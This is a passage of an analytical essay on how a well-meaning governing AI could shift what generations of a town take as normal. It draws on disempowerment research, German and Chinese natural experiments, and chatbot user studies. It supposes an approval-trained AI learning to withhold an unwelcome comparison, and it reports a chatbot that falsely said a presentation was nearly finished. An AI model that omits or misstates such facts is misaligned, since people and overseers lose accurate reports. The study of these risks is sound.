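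If w were 0.8 in the town, the perceived loss would reach 50% after five generations and keep growing, but Richardson's weight measures something different from w. In his model, parents pass on the connection itself, not an account of how things used to be, and a higher weight makes connectedness decline less. The equivalent in the town would be parents taking their children to meetings, so that more of the practice survives. That would raise q but not w. Richardson's figure shows that a model can give families a large role in passing on an attitude, but it is little evidence of how well they pass on a memory of losing it.

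The 0.80 also depends on the rest of the model. Richardson tuned it, along with several other values, to match a single falling curve, and other mechanisms might match that curve as well. The model did not reproduce a partial recovery in the use of nature words after 1990. Richardson says the model may overstate the influence of parents, because economic, technological and cultural change also shape how people feel about nature. The journal published a *Correction* to the paper in 2026, and the weights and the 61.5% are from the original version.

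### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a steady decline, so it doesn't cover a sudden loss. If the AI took away four-fifths of the residents' decisions at once and the practice then stayed at 20, with w at 0.3, the first cohort to come of age afterwards would perceive a loss of 55%, the next 26%, and the two after that 10% and 3%. In this calculation, even an abrupt loss fades in a few generations if the old are the only reminder. In a real town it would probably last longer, because an abolition has a date, people who opposed it and perhaps an anniversary, all of which would help the young to take their elders seriously.

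The model also assumes that elders report their own baseline accurately. Suppose nothing has declined in a second town, but each generation's elders exaggerate how good things were by a fifth. With w at 0.3, the young there would perceive a loss of about 9%. In the first town, which has lost two-thirds of the practice, they perceive 11%. A poll asking the young how much had been lost would get nearly the same answer in both towns.

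The model gives each cohort a single baseline, but the members of a real cohort would disagree. One family in ten might talk about the old meetings constantly, so that their w is 0.9. After five generations, the children in those families would perceive a loss of 59%, while their classmates perceived 11%. Those children might persuade their classmates, or their classmates might dismiss them as cranks. The model can't be used to predict which, because in it people learn only from their elders.

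The model also does not deal with several values at once. The town's residents have lost most of their say and gained good roads. Suppose the roads improve by a fifth each generation while the practice of deciding together shrinks by a fifth. A founder who saw the whole change would have to weigh the loss of two-thirds of the practice against roads two and a half times as good, and might reasonably accept or refuse the exchange. Her descendants in the fifth cohort would think they were weighing a loss of 11% against a gain of 7%, so even if they reached the same verdict, they would not have judged the whole exchange.

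The largest omission may be that V falls at the same rate whatever anybody thinks. In ecology, *An agent-based model of the extinction of experience*, by Reintgen Kamphuisen, Joye and Bolderdijk, lets the amount of nature and people's connection to it affect each other. According to Richardson, the model showed that a vicious cycle sets in once urban greenspace falls below 23%. Something similar could happen in the town. Residents who think little has been lost have little reason to defend what remains, so q might fall as baselines did. It could fall further if the AI based its idea of a good town on what contented residents told it.

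## How a governing AI could reset what people take as normal

In *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, and Barath Raghavan extend Pauly's idea from fish to privacy. They start with an incident in which Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using its generative AI tools. Security experts concluded that Microsoft must have been watching its users. Some people objected to the word "spying" because, they said, everyone expects a cloud company to monitor its service. Schneier and Raghavan think this expectation is a shifted baseline. People once ran software on computers they controlled, and each generation since has taken the privacy of its own youth as normal.

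A lowered baseline can then enter the law. The US Supreme Court has long held that the right to privacy depends on whether a person has a reasonable expectation of it, so if people come to expect less privacy, the courts may protect less. The recovery targets that Pauly criticized have the same weakness, but lawmakers could tell fishery managers to use an earlier year as the baseline, whereas the privacy test refers to expectations by design.

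The analogy has weak points. The essay doesn't measure what people expected at different times. It compares the fall in expectations with fish populations that repeatedly dropped by 80 percent, but that figure describes only the fish. "Expect" can also mean either "predict" or "consider acceptable". Someone may predict that Microsoft will monitor what she types and still think it has no right to. Only a change in what she thinks is acceptable would count as a shifted baseline. A reader commenting under the essay recalled that when Windows XP began requiring activation, fellow students called it an outrage and said they would never use Windows again. One moved to a Mac, and a couple of others kept using an older version for a while before going back. Those who went back may have changed their minds about what was fair, or they may have given up.

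Schneier and Raghavan recommend working out what a healthy system looks like, as they say fisheries scientists now do, instead of comparing this decade with the last. Biologists can estimate how many fish a population needs to replace itself, but nobody can derive a healthy amount of privacy that way. The essay's description of a healthy system includes letting companies recoup the cost of their services, and another reader replied that the sentence should have stopped at people's rights. The town has the same problem, because biology can't determine how much of its own business a town should decide.

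Unlike the grouper in a fishery, a governing AI could also influence what the next generation learns about what was lost, which makes forgetting more likely. In the town, the system that erodes the practice of deciding together would also teach the children, answer their questions, log complaints and work out what residents want. It could unintentionally weaken both the practice and whatever might have reminded people of it.

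Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most developed argument that people could lose influence this way, without a coup or a hostile AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Voters and consumers steer these systems openly, but the systems also need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff offices, so they cannot neglect them for long. If AI takes over the work, that dependence ends. Institutions could then drift away from what people want even while each AI does its own job correctly.

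Culture complicates the argument because it shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as central to human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. By the same reasoning, a society could lose a practice and the wish for it together. Kulveit and colleagues still think it makes sense to ask whether a cultural pattern is good for people. They add that it is hard to appreciate how much institutions' dependence on people has mattered "because we have never seen its absence". The town's later residents would also find this hard to appreciate, because they would never have lived under institutions that depended on people.

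This is an argument illustrated with cases, such as oil states whose rulers can neglect citizens they do not need to tax. It mostly concerns many AI systems that firms and governments adopt because they are competing with each other, whereas the town has one well-meaning AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. The town's steady decline rests on much the same assumption. If the AI broke down for a month and residents had to organize the road crews and the school themselves, one cohort would get practice in making decisions together, and the decline might pause or reverse.

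### What children grow up with

Suppose the AI teaches every child in the town, patiently and well. When children cannot agree on a game, it suggests a fair rota. At sixteen, each child receives a complete draft of the town budget and may change any line, but hardly anyone does because the draft is sensible. They see a school with few quarrels and a budget that needs no changes. They don't notice anything missing, because they have never had to argue for an hour about something that mattered and then live with the result.

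People would have good reasons to choose such an upbringing. Kulveit and colleagues note that the average person cannot easily get limitless affection, patience and understanding from other people. AI can supply these, along with mentoring and teaching, on a scale that people cannot match.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, explain why developers could miss the harm. Developers commonly train conversational systems on quick signals of approval, such as a user's rating of a reply or a choice between two replies. A reply that saves effort gets a good rating at once, while the loss of a skill through disuse may take years to show. Denton and colleagues call this narrow focus alignment myopia. The research they review includes a year-long study of cancer specialists, which found early gains in productivity and a gradual loss of expertise. They also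 describe concerns that people used to an agreeable AI may become less able to tolerate disagreement and the effort that human relationships take, which are both a large part of a town meeting.

Measuring only how well a person and an AI perform together can completely miss the decline in what the person can do alone. Suppose a class plans the summer fair with the AI's help and scores 90 out of 100 every year, while the score the pupils could get alone falls from 60 to 30. The joint score stays level because the AI makes up the difference. To detect the decline, someone would have to make the pupils plan a fair without help, and that year's fair would be worse.

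Repeating that test now and then, or leaving children some decisions that matter, would weaken the link between the AI and the falling baseline. The AI could arrange this itself, since Denton and colleagues cite emerging evidence that carefully designed AI can support learning over time. But an AI that learned from this year's ratings would be under pressure to step in and save the fair.

*The Generational Long View of AI* follows a similar concern across generations, which few other frameworks do. The paper considers what happens if AI systems become remarkably successful, and uses the term "silent cognitive erosion" for a gradual weakening of people's capacity for independent judgement and oversight, silent because efficiency and convenience may keep improving throughout. The framework is conceptual, and its author says that it does not make predictions.

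### No town next door

In the arithmetic model of the town, a baseline comes from what people see, what their elders tell them or a founding record. A neighbouring town that still governs itself could provide one too. A resident could attend a meeting there about the swimming pool and see what her own town used to do, without anyone having to remember it.

Comparisons with other societies can destabilize a country. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could keep a society's institutions stable for millions of years. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier". They point out that this kind of outside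 influence would disappear in a highly unified world.

One AI running every town could reset what people take as normal without forbidding anything. If a bus scheme worked well in one place, the AI would use it in others. A resident who travelled would find good roads, punctual buses and meetings with little to decide wherever she went, and she would reasonably conclude that towns are like that. Kulveit and colleagues raise a related problem in measuring people's loss of influence, writing that "we lack external reference points" for many of the systems they would like to assess. They also argue that customs that badly harmed a community have tended to disappear when that community failed in competition with others, a check that requires more than one community.

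Keeping some towns under other arrangements, such as a committee or an AI that someone else had built, would give people a comparison that doesn't depend on the governing AI. The comparison would still mislead if those towns were declining as well. Suppose a practice starts at a level of 100 in both the AI's town and a neighbouring town, and each generation the AI's town loses a fifth of it while the neighbour loses a tenth. After five generations the AI's town is at 33 and the neighbour is at 59. A visitor from the AI's town would see that her town had about 45% less of the practice than the neighbour, but it had actually lost 67%.

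A neighbouring town that still governs itself might not last, either. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and institutions that resist handing work to AI to lose out to those that hand it over. A self-governing town with worse roads could lose its young people to other towns, and visitors might notice the bad roads before they noticed that residents made their own decisions. If so, the town would have to choose deliberately to keep governing itself and accept the disadvantages.

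### Whom children ask

A child who wonders why the town hall is so large could ask her grandfather, who would tell her about the night residents fought over the bridge. She is more likely to ask the AI, which answers at once. It may correctly reply that the hall seats 400 and that a choir uses it on Thursdays, but that would not change her baseline.

Denton and colleagues cite researchers who worry about this on a larger scale. If people routinely ask chatbots to recall dates, events and shared stories instead of piecing them together in conversation with each other, AI may change how a society maintains and passes on its memory. No measurements support this warning yet. It is also possible that children who can ask a chatbot anything, as often as they like, will learn more history than their grandparents did.

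In the model, either outcome is possible. Suppose the young move two-thirds of their trust in their elders to the AI, so that the elders' weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If the AI describes the town as it is now, the transferred weight goes to the present, and the perceived loss levels off below 3% instead of at 11%. If the AI tells them about the founders' town every time, the weight goes to the founding record, and the fifth cohort perceives a loss of about 32%. This second AI would do more to keep people aware of the past than the grandfather, because his own baseline had already shifted before he told his stories.

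An AI could answer every question truthfully and still leave a whole generation believing that the town had always been this way, because children have to know what to ask. A child who asked whether the buses were good would get an honest answer, as would one who asked whether people were allowed to hold meetings, which they are. But only someone who already suspected that meetings used to matter would ask how many decisions they once made.

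Teachers could help by having children interview old residents and compare what they hear with the AI's account, much as Dannevig compared old fishers with young ones. The AI could also include the history in its answer when a child asks about the hall. This would be easy to build, though children may not always want the longer answer.

### When the complaints stop

People who remember the meetings can complain about losing them, which informs the AI and reminds the young. Suppose the AI receives 400 complaints about residents' lack of say in its first year, 40 in its thirtieth and none in its seventieth. If it treats complaints as a measure of failure, it would conclude that it had steadily improved. Younger residents, hearing no complaints, would assume that nothing is wrong.

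Complaints might fade while the people who remember what was lost are still alive. Denton and colleagues suggest that taking emotional troubles to personal AI systems may weaken the shared feelings, such as public grief or outrage, that can lead to collective recognition and civic action. In the town, a founder who misses the meetings might tell her AI companion about them every evening and feel better, but her neighbours would never hear about it.

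Some of this could change if people lived much longer. Forethought's paper describes how views in democracies change as one generation replaces the next, and includes the possibility that medical progress might end ageing. The founders would then still be alive to object, unless they had already forgotten what earlier conditions were like, which is called personal amnesia.

An easier remedy is to log whether each complaint ended because the AI settled it, the resident withdrew it, or the resident died. If most of the 400 had died still wanting their meetings back, the fall in complaints to zero would be little evidence that residents were satisfied. The log could not show whether the complaints were justified, since some of the founders may have been objecting to real improvements, but it would stop the AI from counting a death as a satisfied resident.

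### A target that moves

So far the AI has pursued the same aims as on the day it took over. But if it is supposed to serve the residents, it has to find out what they want, and the obvious way is to ask those now alive. The AI taught them, and they grew up in a town it runs.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe the same loop in an imagined radiology service. Junior doctors learn to read scans from images an AI has marked up, while senior doctors, out of practice, catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. Both groups confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. Its agreement with the doctors would look excellent, but some errors would be invisible to everyone involved.

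The usual mathematical description of a learning system is a Markov decision process, in which the system chooses actions one after another, and the world's response to each action and the reward for each result are fixed in advance. But Trivedi and colleagues point out that people adapt to a system once it is in use, which can change both the responses and whatever stands in for the reward. Often this makes the system's job harder. In another of their scenarios, restaurants overbook because reservation systems make phantom bookings, and the restaurants end up with empty tables. The town's residents instead come to like what the AI provides, so its approval ratings hold up as it moves away from what the founders wanted.

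Small shifts in what residents value could add up over generations. To illustrate with invented numbers, as in the model of the town's baseline, suppose the founders score 100 for how much they value deciding things together. The AI begins by aiming at 100, but it slightly underrates the practice in how it runs the town, so the first generation to grow up under it scores 98. If the AI takes its aims from living people, it now aims at 98, and the next generation scores 96. After ten generations the AI aims at 80. Yet in every generation its aims were within 2 points of what the residents wanted, so anyone who compared the two would have found the AI almost perfectly aligned.

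Now let the AI give a weight k to the founding record and the remaining weight to living people. If D is the distance between the AI's aims and the founders' values, then one generation later:

D(next) = (1 − k) × (D + e)

Each generation moves e points further from the starting value, and the record then pulls the AI back by a share k of the whole distance. The pull strengthens as the distance grows, so the AI's drift settles where the pull equals e, at (1 − k)e/k. With k at 0.2 and e at 2, this is 1.6/0.2, or 8 points, so the AI would end up aiming at 92 and the residents would value the practice at 90.

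| Weight k on the founding record | Drift after ten generations | If the shifts never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | keeps growing |
| 0.05 | 15 points | settles at 38 points |
| 0.1 | 12 points | settles at 18 points |
| 0.2 | 7 points | settles at 8 points |
| 0.5 | 2 points | settles at 2 points |

A weight of 0.05 on the record does little within ten generations, though it eventually stops the drift. With no record, the drift reaches 20 points because the AI underrates the same thing in every generation. If each generation instead moved 2 points up or down at random, many of the moves would cancel, and the AI would typically end up about 6 points from where it started.

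The anchor holds back improvements as well as losses, because the equation treats them the same way. Suppose the founders allowed only householders to vote at their meetings, and later residents concluded after long argument that everyone should. If those residents had moved 30 points from the founders for good reasons and stayed there, an AI with k at 0.2 would move only 24. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. That exception would be hard to use in the town, because voting on common affairs is part of the practice that has worn away, and the voters learned from the AI what a normal town is like.

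### Beliefs that harden

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a related loop between people and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs to them, and learn them again. Qiu and colleagues expect the loop to entrench existing beliefs, reduce the variety of opinion and sometimes lock in a false belief.

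In their mathematical model, one AI and a number of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each keeps taking measurements with random errors. The people also consult the AI, which has combined everyone's beliefs into its own. They treat its answer as independent evidence, but the answer already contains what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

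Whether the group arrives at the truth depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Let N be the total number of agents, including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, the group arrives at the truth. If it is more than 1, the group is certain not to, and in simulations it became confident in a false value. With one AI and 100 people, the group fails to reach the truth if λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust each voice less as a group grows, so a large population does not guarantee that (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1.

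They then had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on four contentious questions from a Reddit debating forum, while another copy played an expert who could see everyone's opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the scale. Copies of a single model may agree with each other more readily than people would, so the simulation shows how the loop could work but not how strong it is.

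Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three switches to a newer model version that they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred.

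The lock-in hypothesis predicts that beliefs will narrow and harden, whereas the town's values keep sliding. Both could happen at once. The belief that "we run our own town" could harden in the AI's first years and outlast actual self-government, as residents and the AI repeated it to each other. The town would be worse off than the group in the mathematical model, because those agents keep measuring the truth for themselves, while no one born after the AI took over can measure what the town was like before.

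Qiu and colleagues observe that current alignment methods assume the AI system cannot influence the human feedback it learns from. A governing AI could influence that feedback by changing what people want, so it would need evidence of their wishes that it had not helped to shape. A founding record qualifies if nobody has altered it. The answers of people who had lived away from the AI's influence for some years might also help, if there were anywhere they could do so.

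### An AI that remembers

The AI might also be the only one in the town that never forgets, since it does not die and could store a more exact record of the founders' values than any person could remember. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a computer can keep many copies of the same data and use the rest to correct a damaged one. If errors occur independently, the chance that most copies are wrong at once falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. With copies spread across the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy the information.

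The proposal goes beyond storing documents. The Bible's authors did not write down enough of their views for anyone to know what they would have thought of technologies they never imagined. An AI could spend a long time talking with the founders about difficult cases and then judge new ones as they would have. To keep the AI's judgement from drifting, an institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision. It could also start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and compare their answers.

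Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the case for preserving information is solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems can acquire the intended goals and keep them, and they mostly argue that such stability is feasible, without claiming that it is likely. If they are right about storage, the town's AI could make a comparison that no resident could. It could start a copy that had learned nothing since the first year, show it the present town and ask whether the founders would have accepted it. In the arithmetic model, that copy's baseline would stay at 100. After five generations it would report a loss of 67%, while the young would perceive a loss of 11%.

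This would work only if the original copy understood what the founders cared about. If the town's AI had a gap in its aims, a perfect copy would have the same gap and might see nothing wrong with the empty meetings. The founders' own words, stored just as exactly, could contain what the AI had missed. So it matters whether the AI preserves the evidence of what people valued as well as its own conclusions.

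The AI's exact memory also doesn't help residents until it reaches them, and few would think to ask for it. The AI could publish the comparison every year without being asked, but telling contented people that they have lost two-thirds of something would probably make them less content, at least for a while. A system that learned from the kind of quick approval that Denton and colleagues describe would therefore tend to learn to omit the comparison, which would not require lying. If it did publish the figure, residents might read it with mild interest, as they would a note on how many blacksmiths the town once had.

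## Evidence that schools, regimes and AI tools change what a generation takes as normal

No AI has governed a town, so researchers can't study children who grew up under one. But governments have long run schools, broadcasters and whole economies, and researchers have measured how a few of these affected people's opinions. They did so using natural experiments, in which accidents of history put similar people under different conditions.

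A natural experiment needs a comparison group of people who resemble those under study but did not live through the same thing. A government that covered the whole world might leave no such group. The relevant questions for each case are therefore who the comparison group was and whether anyone like them would exist under a governing AI.

### East and West Germans

After the Second World War, the Allies divided Germany for reasons unrelated to what Germans in either half thought about the state. East Germans then lived for 45 years under a communist government that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed income, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In 1990 the East adopted the West's political and economic system. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used West Germans' views to estimate what East Germans might have thought without communism.

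The data come from a yearly household survey. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The five possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces", and the researchers counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for the state. In 1997, people who had lived in the East were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely, depending on the question, to support the state than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation.

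Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also tested whether decades under an intrusive state had turned East Germans against it. Instead, East Germans wanted more of the state involvement they had been used to.

Some of the gap has other causes. The eastern states were poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country, which gave people there a reason to like state spending. These transfers explain about a quarter of the gap. The effect of migration is harder to separate out. Around 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and if those who disliked the state were the most likely to leave, the people who stayed would have been more in favour of it from the start. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because individuals' opinions changed after 1990, but it may still explain part of the gap.

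East Germans may also have learned from experience that the state did some of these jobs well. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln answer that West Germans would then want the same arrangements, unless they lacked information. But West Germans had never lived with those arrangements, so they did lack a fairly important source of information. As with the villagers and their summer fair, the survey cannot distinguish people who got used to the state doing these jobs from people who learned that it did them well.

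The best evidence that the years under communism mattered is that the gap between East and West Germans is larger among older people. East Germans born after 1975, who spent only their childhood and early teens under communism, were 3 to 11 points more likely to support the state than West Germans born in the same years. Among people born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points.

Older East Germans were keener on the state than younger ones, but in the West older people tended to be less keen, so ageing alone does not explain the eastern pattern. Without the western answers, a researcher might have put the pattern down to age, since older people draw pensions and need care. Most of Soga and Gaston's 73 studies of perceptions of nature had no such check.

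A worldwide AI would leave no outside group for comparison. When the same survey repeated its questions in 2017, 48% of people from the East and 35% of people from the West thought the state should look after families. Without the western figure, 48% would look like an even split, and nobody would have a reason to call it high.

### How long the difference lasted

The gap between East and West narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002. About two-thirds of the change came from people changing their minds, and one-third from older people dying and younger people coming of age. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that, if the gap kept closing at the same rate, it would be gone 20 to 40 years after reunification.

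By 2017 the gap between East and West Germans was narrowing much more slowly on most of the questions, and people the survey had followed since 1997 showed no significant further convergence after 2002. On support for the sick, the gap closed by only 1.5 points in 15 years and still stood at 9.8. At that pace it would take about another century to disappear. West Germans, the comparison group, had meanwhile also come to favour a larger role for the state.

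The 2017 survey also included 867 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived under communism. Those with at least one parent from the East leaned more towards the state than the others on all five questions, though the sample was small and the difference was reasonably clear on only two. Being born in an eastern state made no significant difference, but their parents' opinions strongly predicted their own.

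This is the most encouraging finding here for anyone worried about the town, because parents seem able to hand on a preference formed under one system to children who know only the next. But as in Richardson's model of families and nature, they hand on an attitude, which a child can inherit without knowing anything about East Germany. These parents also had an easier job than the town's founders would, because Germany still has a large welfare state and their children could see roughly what they were talking about. A founder would be praising town meetings that by then decided very little.

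Contact with the other system may have helped to change minds. Some 7% of the East Germans in the survey had moved to the West. Relative to West Germans, those who stayed in the East favoured the state at least twice as strongly as those who had moved. Living among West Germans may have changed the movers, or people less attached to the state may have been more likely to move. The data fit either explanation. Under a single governing AI, people would have no other system to move to.

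### Chinese students with old and new textbooks

The Chinese government set out to change what pupils thought, and said so in published documents. In one memo, the State Council, the country's highest administrative body, called the socialization of young people an "important and urgent strategic task". Between 2004 and 2010, the provinces introduced new textbooks for the compulsory senior high school politics course. The new books added sections on the source of the government's authority and on the difference between orderly and disorderly political participation. They also warned that markets left alone lead to waste, instability and wide income gaps.

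The provinces did not all switch in the same year, because each had to train teachers and prepare materials first. Within a province, pupils who entered high school in the year of the switch used the new books for all three years, while those who had entered a year earlier used the old ones. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used these differences between provinces and entry years in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Almost 95% picked out the textbook cover expected for their home province and entry year.

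An invented example shows why the staggered start was useful. Suppose pupils' trust in officials scores 50 out of 100 in two provinces that use the old textbooks. The next year one province switches to the new books, and its new pupils score 58, while those in the other province score 52. Trust would evidently have risen 2 points without the new books, so the books account for 6 points of the 8-point rise. If both provinces had switched together, both would have scored 58, and nobody could have separated the books' effect from that of everything else that happened that year.

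Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common and less effective. They rated China as more democratic, but were also warier of unconstrained democracy and free markets. The shifts were between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, this moves the average student from the middle of the old-textbook group to somewhere between its 54th and 58th percentile. Rewriting one school subject once produced this change, which is modest for each student but noticeable across a generation.

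The ratings for democracy are the closest that any of these studies comes to a shifted baseline. Students at the same university, born a year or so apart, rated China's democracy in the same month, so a change in the country cannot explain why those taught from the new textbooks rated it higher. The new books described elections for village heads and local People's Congresses, so their readers may have known more about how China was governed. Or the books may have lowered their standard for democracy, by teaching that it amounts to taking part in politics under the Party's leadership.

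The new textbooks did not have all the effects the government wanted. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity moved in the intended direction, while their concern for the environment moved slightly away from the government's aim, possibly because they saw environmental protection as an obstacle to economic growth. Neither change was statistically significant. Behaviour changed less than opinion did. Students with the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but their political activity did not differ significantly from that of other students, though the first-year students among them had hardly had a chance to vote.

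Cantoni and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the students were just repeating what they thought the government wanted to hear. The answers were spread widely, with more students rating their trust in the police at 2 out of 5 than at 5. Trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organizations and people in general was no different between the two groups, so the new books had not just made students more agreeable. The researchers accept, however, that a curriculum could change what people consider acceptable to say, and that this would matter in its own right. A governing AI that learned what residents wanted from surveys would get the same answers whether residents had changed their views or only what they were willing to say.

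The study has other limits. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates responded to the online survey. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who had not taken part, and the effect went in the same direction on 8 of the 12 groups of questions, but the results were quite different on two of the others. Peking University also admits an unusual set of students. The oldest respondents had left school only about four years earlier, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasted into middle age.

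A worldwide AI wouldn't need to train teachers province by province, so it could change what every child learned about town government on the same day. That would leave no comparison group, even if the AI didn't intend to hide anything. If it instead introduced changes in stages, as software companies often do to catch faults, a study like this one would still be possible.

The textbooks themselves might disappear too. Cantoni and colleagues could show what had changed because they had both the old and new editions. They searched them for 1,166 words from the State Council's memo and found that the 67 words concerning the attitudes the government most wanted to change had become much more frequent. An AI tutor that talks to each child separately produces no editions to compare. Unless somebody kept the conversations, or a fair sample of them, a researcher fifty years later could not establish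 what the children had learned.

### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

Some people who went to school under the Nazi government, which lasted twelve years, were still answering surveys six decades later. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses the 1996 and 2006 waves of a national survey that included seven questions about attitudes to Jews. The sample is limited to people whose parents and grandparents were German, which leaves 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. The paper classes respondents as "committed anti-Semites" if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions. These asked whether Jews have too much influence in the world, share the blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

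About 4% of all respondents met this definition, but about 10% of those born in the 1930s did. After adjusting for sex, education and other characteristics, people born in that decade were an estimated 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than other respondents, of whom 3.6% met the definition. People born in the 1920s were also more hostile, on average across all seven questions, than older and younger respondents.

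The comparison group was people who had finished school before 1933 or started it after 1945. In general, people born later were less anti-Semitic, but the 1930s cohort departs from that trend. Its share was more than double that of the decades on either side.

People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger as children, which might have embittered them, but the geography of the results makes this less likely to be the main explanation. Voigtländer and Voth compared districts by their votes between 1890 and 1912 for parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme. In the third of districts where those parties had done worst, a little more than 2% of people today were committed anti-Semites, against nearly 8% in the third where they had done best. The Nazi years also had the largest effect where the parties had been strong. There is no obvious reason why wartime hardship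 would match voting patterns from before the First World War. Differences in exposure to radio or in the strength of the local Nazi party explained much less, and the researchers think that schools probably had the most influence.

Children seem to have been susceptible very early. Those born in 1939 were only six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth quote the memoirs of Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth. He and the other five- and six-year-olds knew nothing of the freedom of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Hitler, and he recalled that they took in nationalist instruction "as naturally as our morning milk". This is a first-hand account of generational amnesia, though the adults around him had all lived in the republic, which had ended only a few years before.

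These findings suggest that early opinions lasted longer than they did in East Germany. Many East Germans had moved towards western views within a dozen years of reunification, but the 1930s cohort still differed from neighbouring cohorts after half a century in a democratic country that officially condemned Nazi ideas. Nobody measured the same people's opinions in 1945, so their hostility to Jews may have fallen a long way and still been unusually high. One possible reason for the difference is that people regularly see how pensions and sickness benefits work, whereas someone who avoids Jews gets little evidence about them. It is hard to say whether a desire for self-government would resemble views on welfare or antisemitism.

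Lessons also worked best where they agreed with what local adults already thought. Children in the town might therefore be most likely to accept an account describing the old meetings as tedious and unnecessary in families where the grandparents had found them tedious. This extrapolates from hatred to boredom, so it should not carry much weight.

The survey could compare the 1930s cohort with younger people because the regime fell. If an AI government never fell, the only people left to compare would be those schooled before it, and they would eventually die. Someone who finished school at 18 in the year the AI took over would be 90 after 72 years. Not long after that, almost everyone alive would have gone to school under the AI.

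Slow change would be harder to detect than the effect of a twelve-year regime, even if everyone were still alive. On a chart of anti-Semitism by birth decade, people born in the 1930s stand out as a spike because the Nazi schools opened and closed within a short period. The general decline in anti-Semitism across the same chart isn't attributed to a single cause in this way, because a gradual trend could have many causes. If the AI weakened the practice of deciding things together by a fifth in each generation, the effect would also look like a gradual trend, and it would be hard to attribute to the AI.

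Deaths can also hide an effect from a survey. Committed anti-Semites were unusually common among women born in the 1920s, but not among men. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had especially high casualties, and had died before they could be surveyed. Consistent with this, fewer men of that age survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity. Any attempt to learn from a cohort's survivors can have the same problem, since the people who felt most strongly may be missing.

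### Adults who remember doing without

The three governments wanted, to varying degrees, to change what people thought. A company that sells a chatbot mostly wants people to use it. Its effects on what they regard as normal would be by-products, as they would be in the town. Studies of chatbot users are therefore relevant, even though chatbots do not run anything.

Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore from April to June 2025 (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). The participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them and watched them at home and at work. Most of the team worked for Google, which sells chatbots, or for the consultancy Gemic.

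People commonly reported that using AI had made them more capable. They wrote better emails, thought more clearly and handled difficult colleagues with more confidence. Errors did little to put them off. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. She thought AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

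Many of the same people worried about what they were losing. Travis, an American who used AI to help with data analysis, noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head, because he was "getting dumb". Valerie, in Singapore, had gained time for two-hour lunches with her colleagues and did not want to become too reliant on AI, but neither she nor Travis planned to use it less.

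Travis could catch himself because he remembered doing sums without help. In principle, the cancer specialists in the year-long study that Denton and colleagues described could also have noticed their expertise fading, because they had a personal baseline. A decline from such a baseline is deskilling. Medical educators use a separate word, "never-skilling", for what may happen to trainees who work with AI from the beginning and never acquire the skill. These trainees would have no earlier ability to remember. They might know that they can't read a scan unaided but not feel that anything had gone wrong, just as most drivers aren't troubled that they can't repair an engine.

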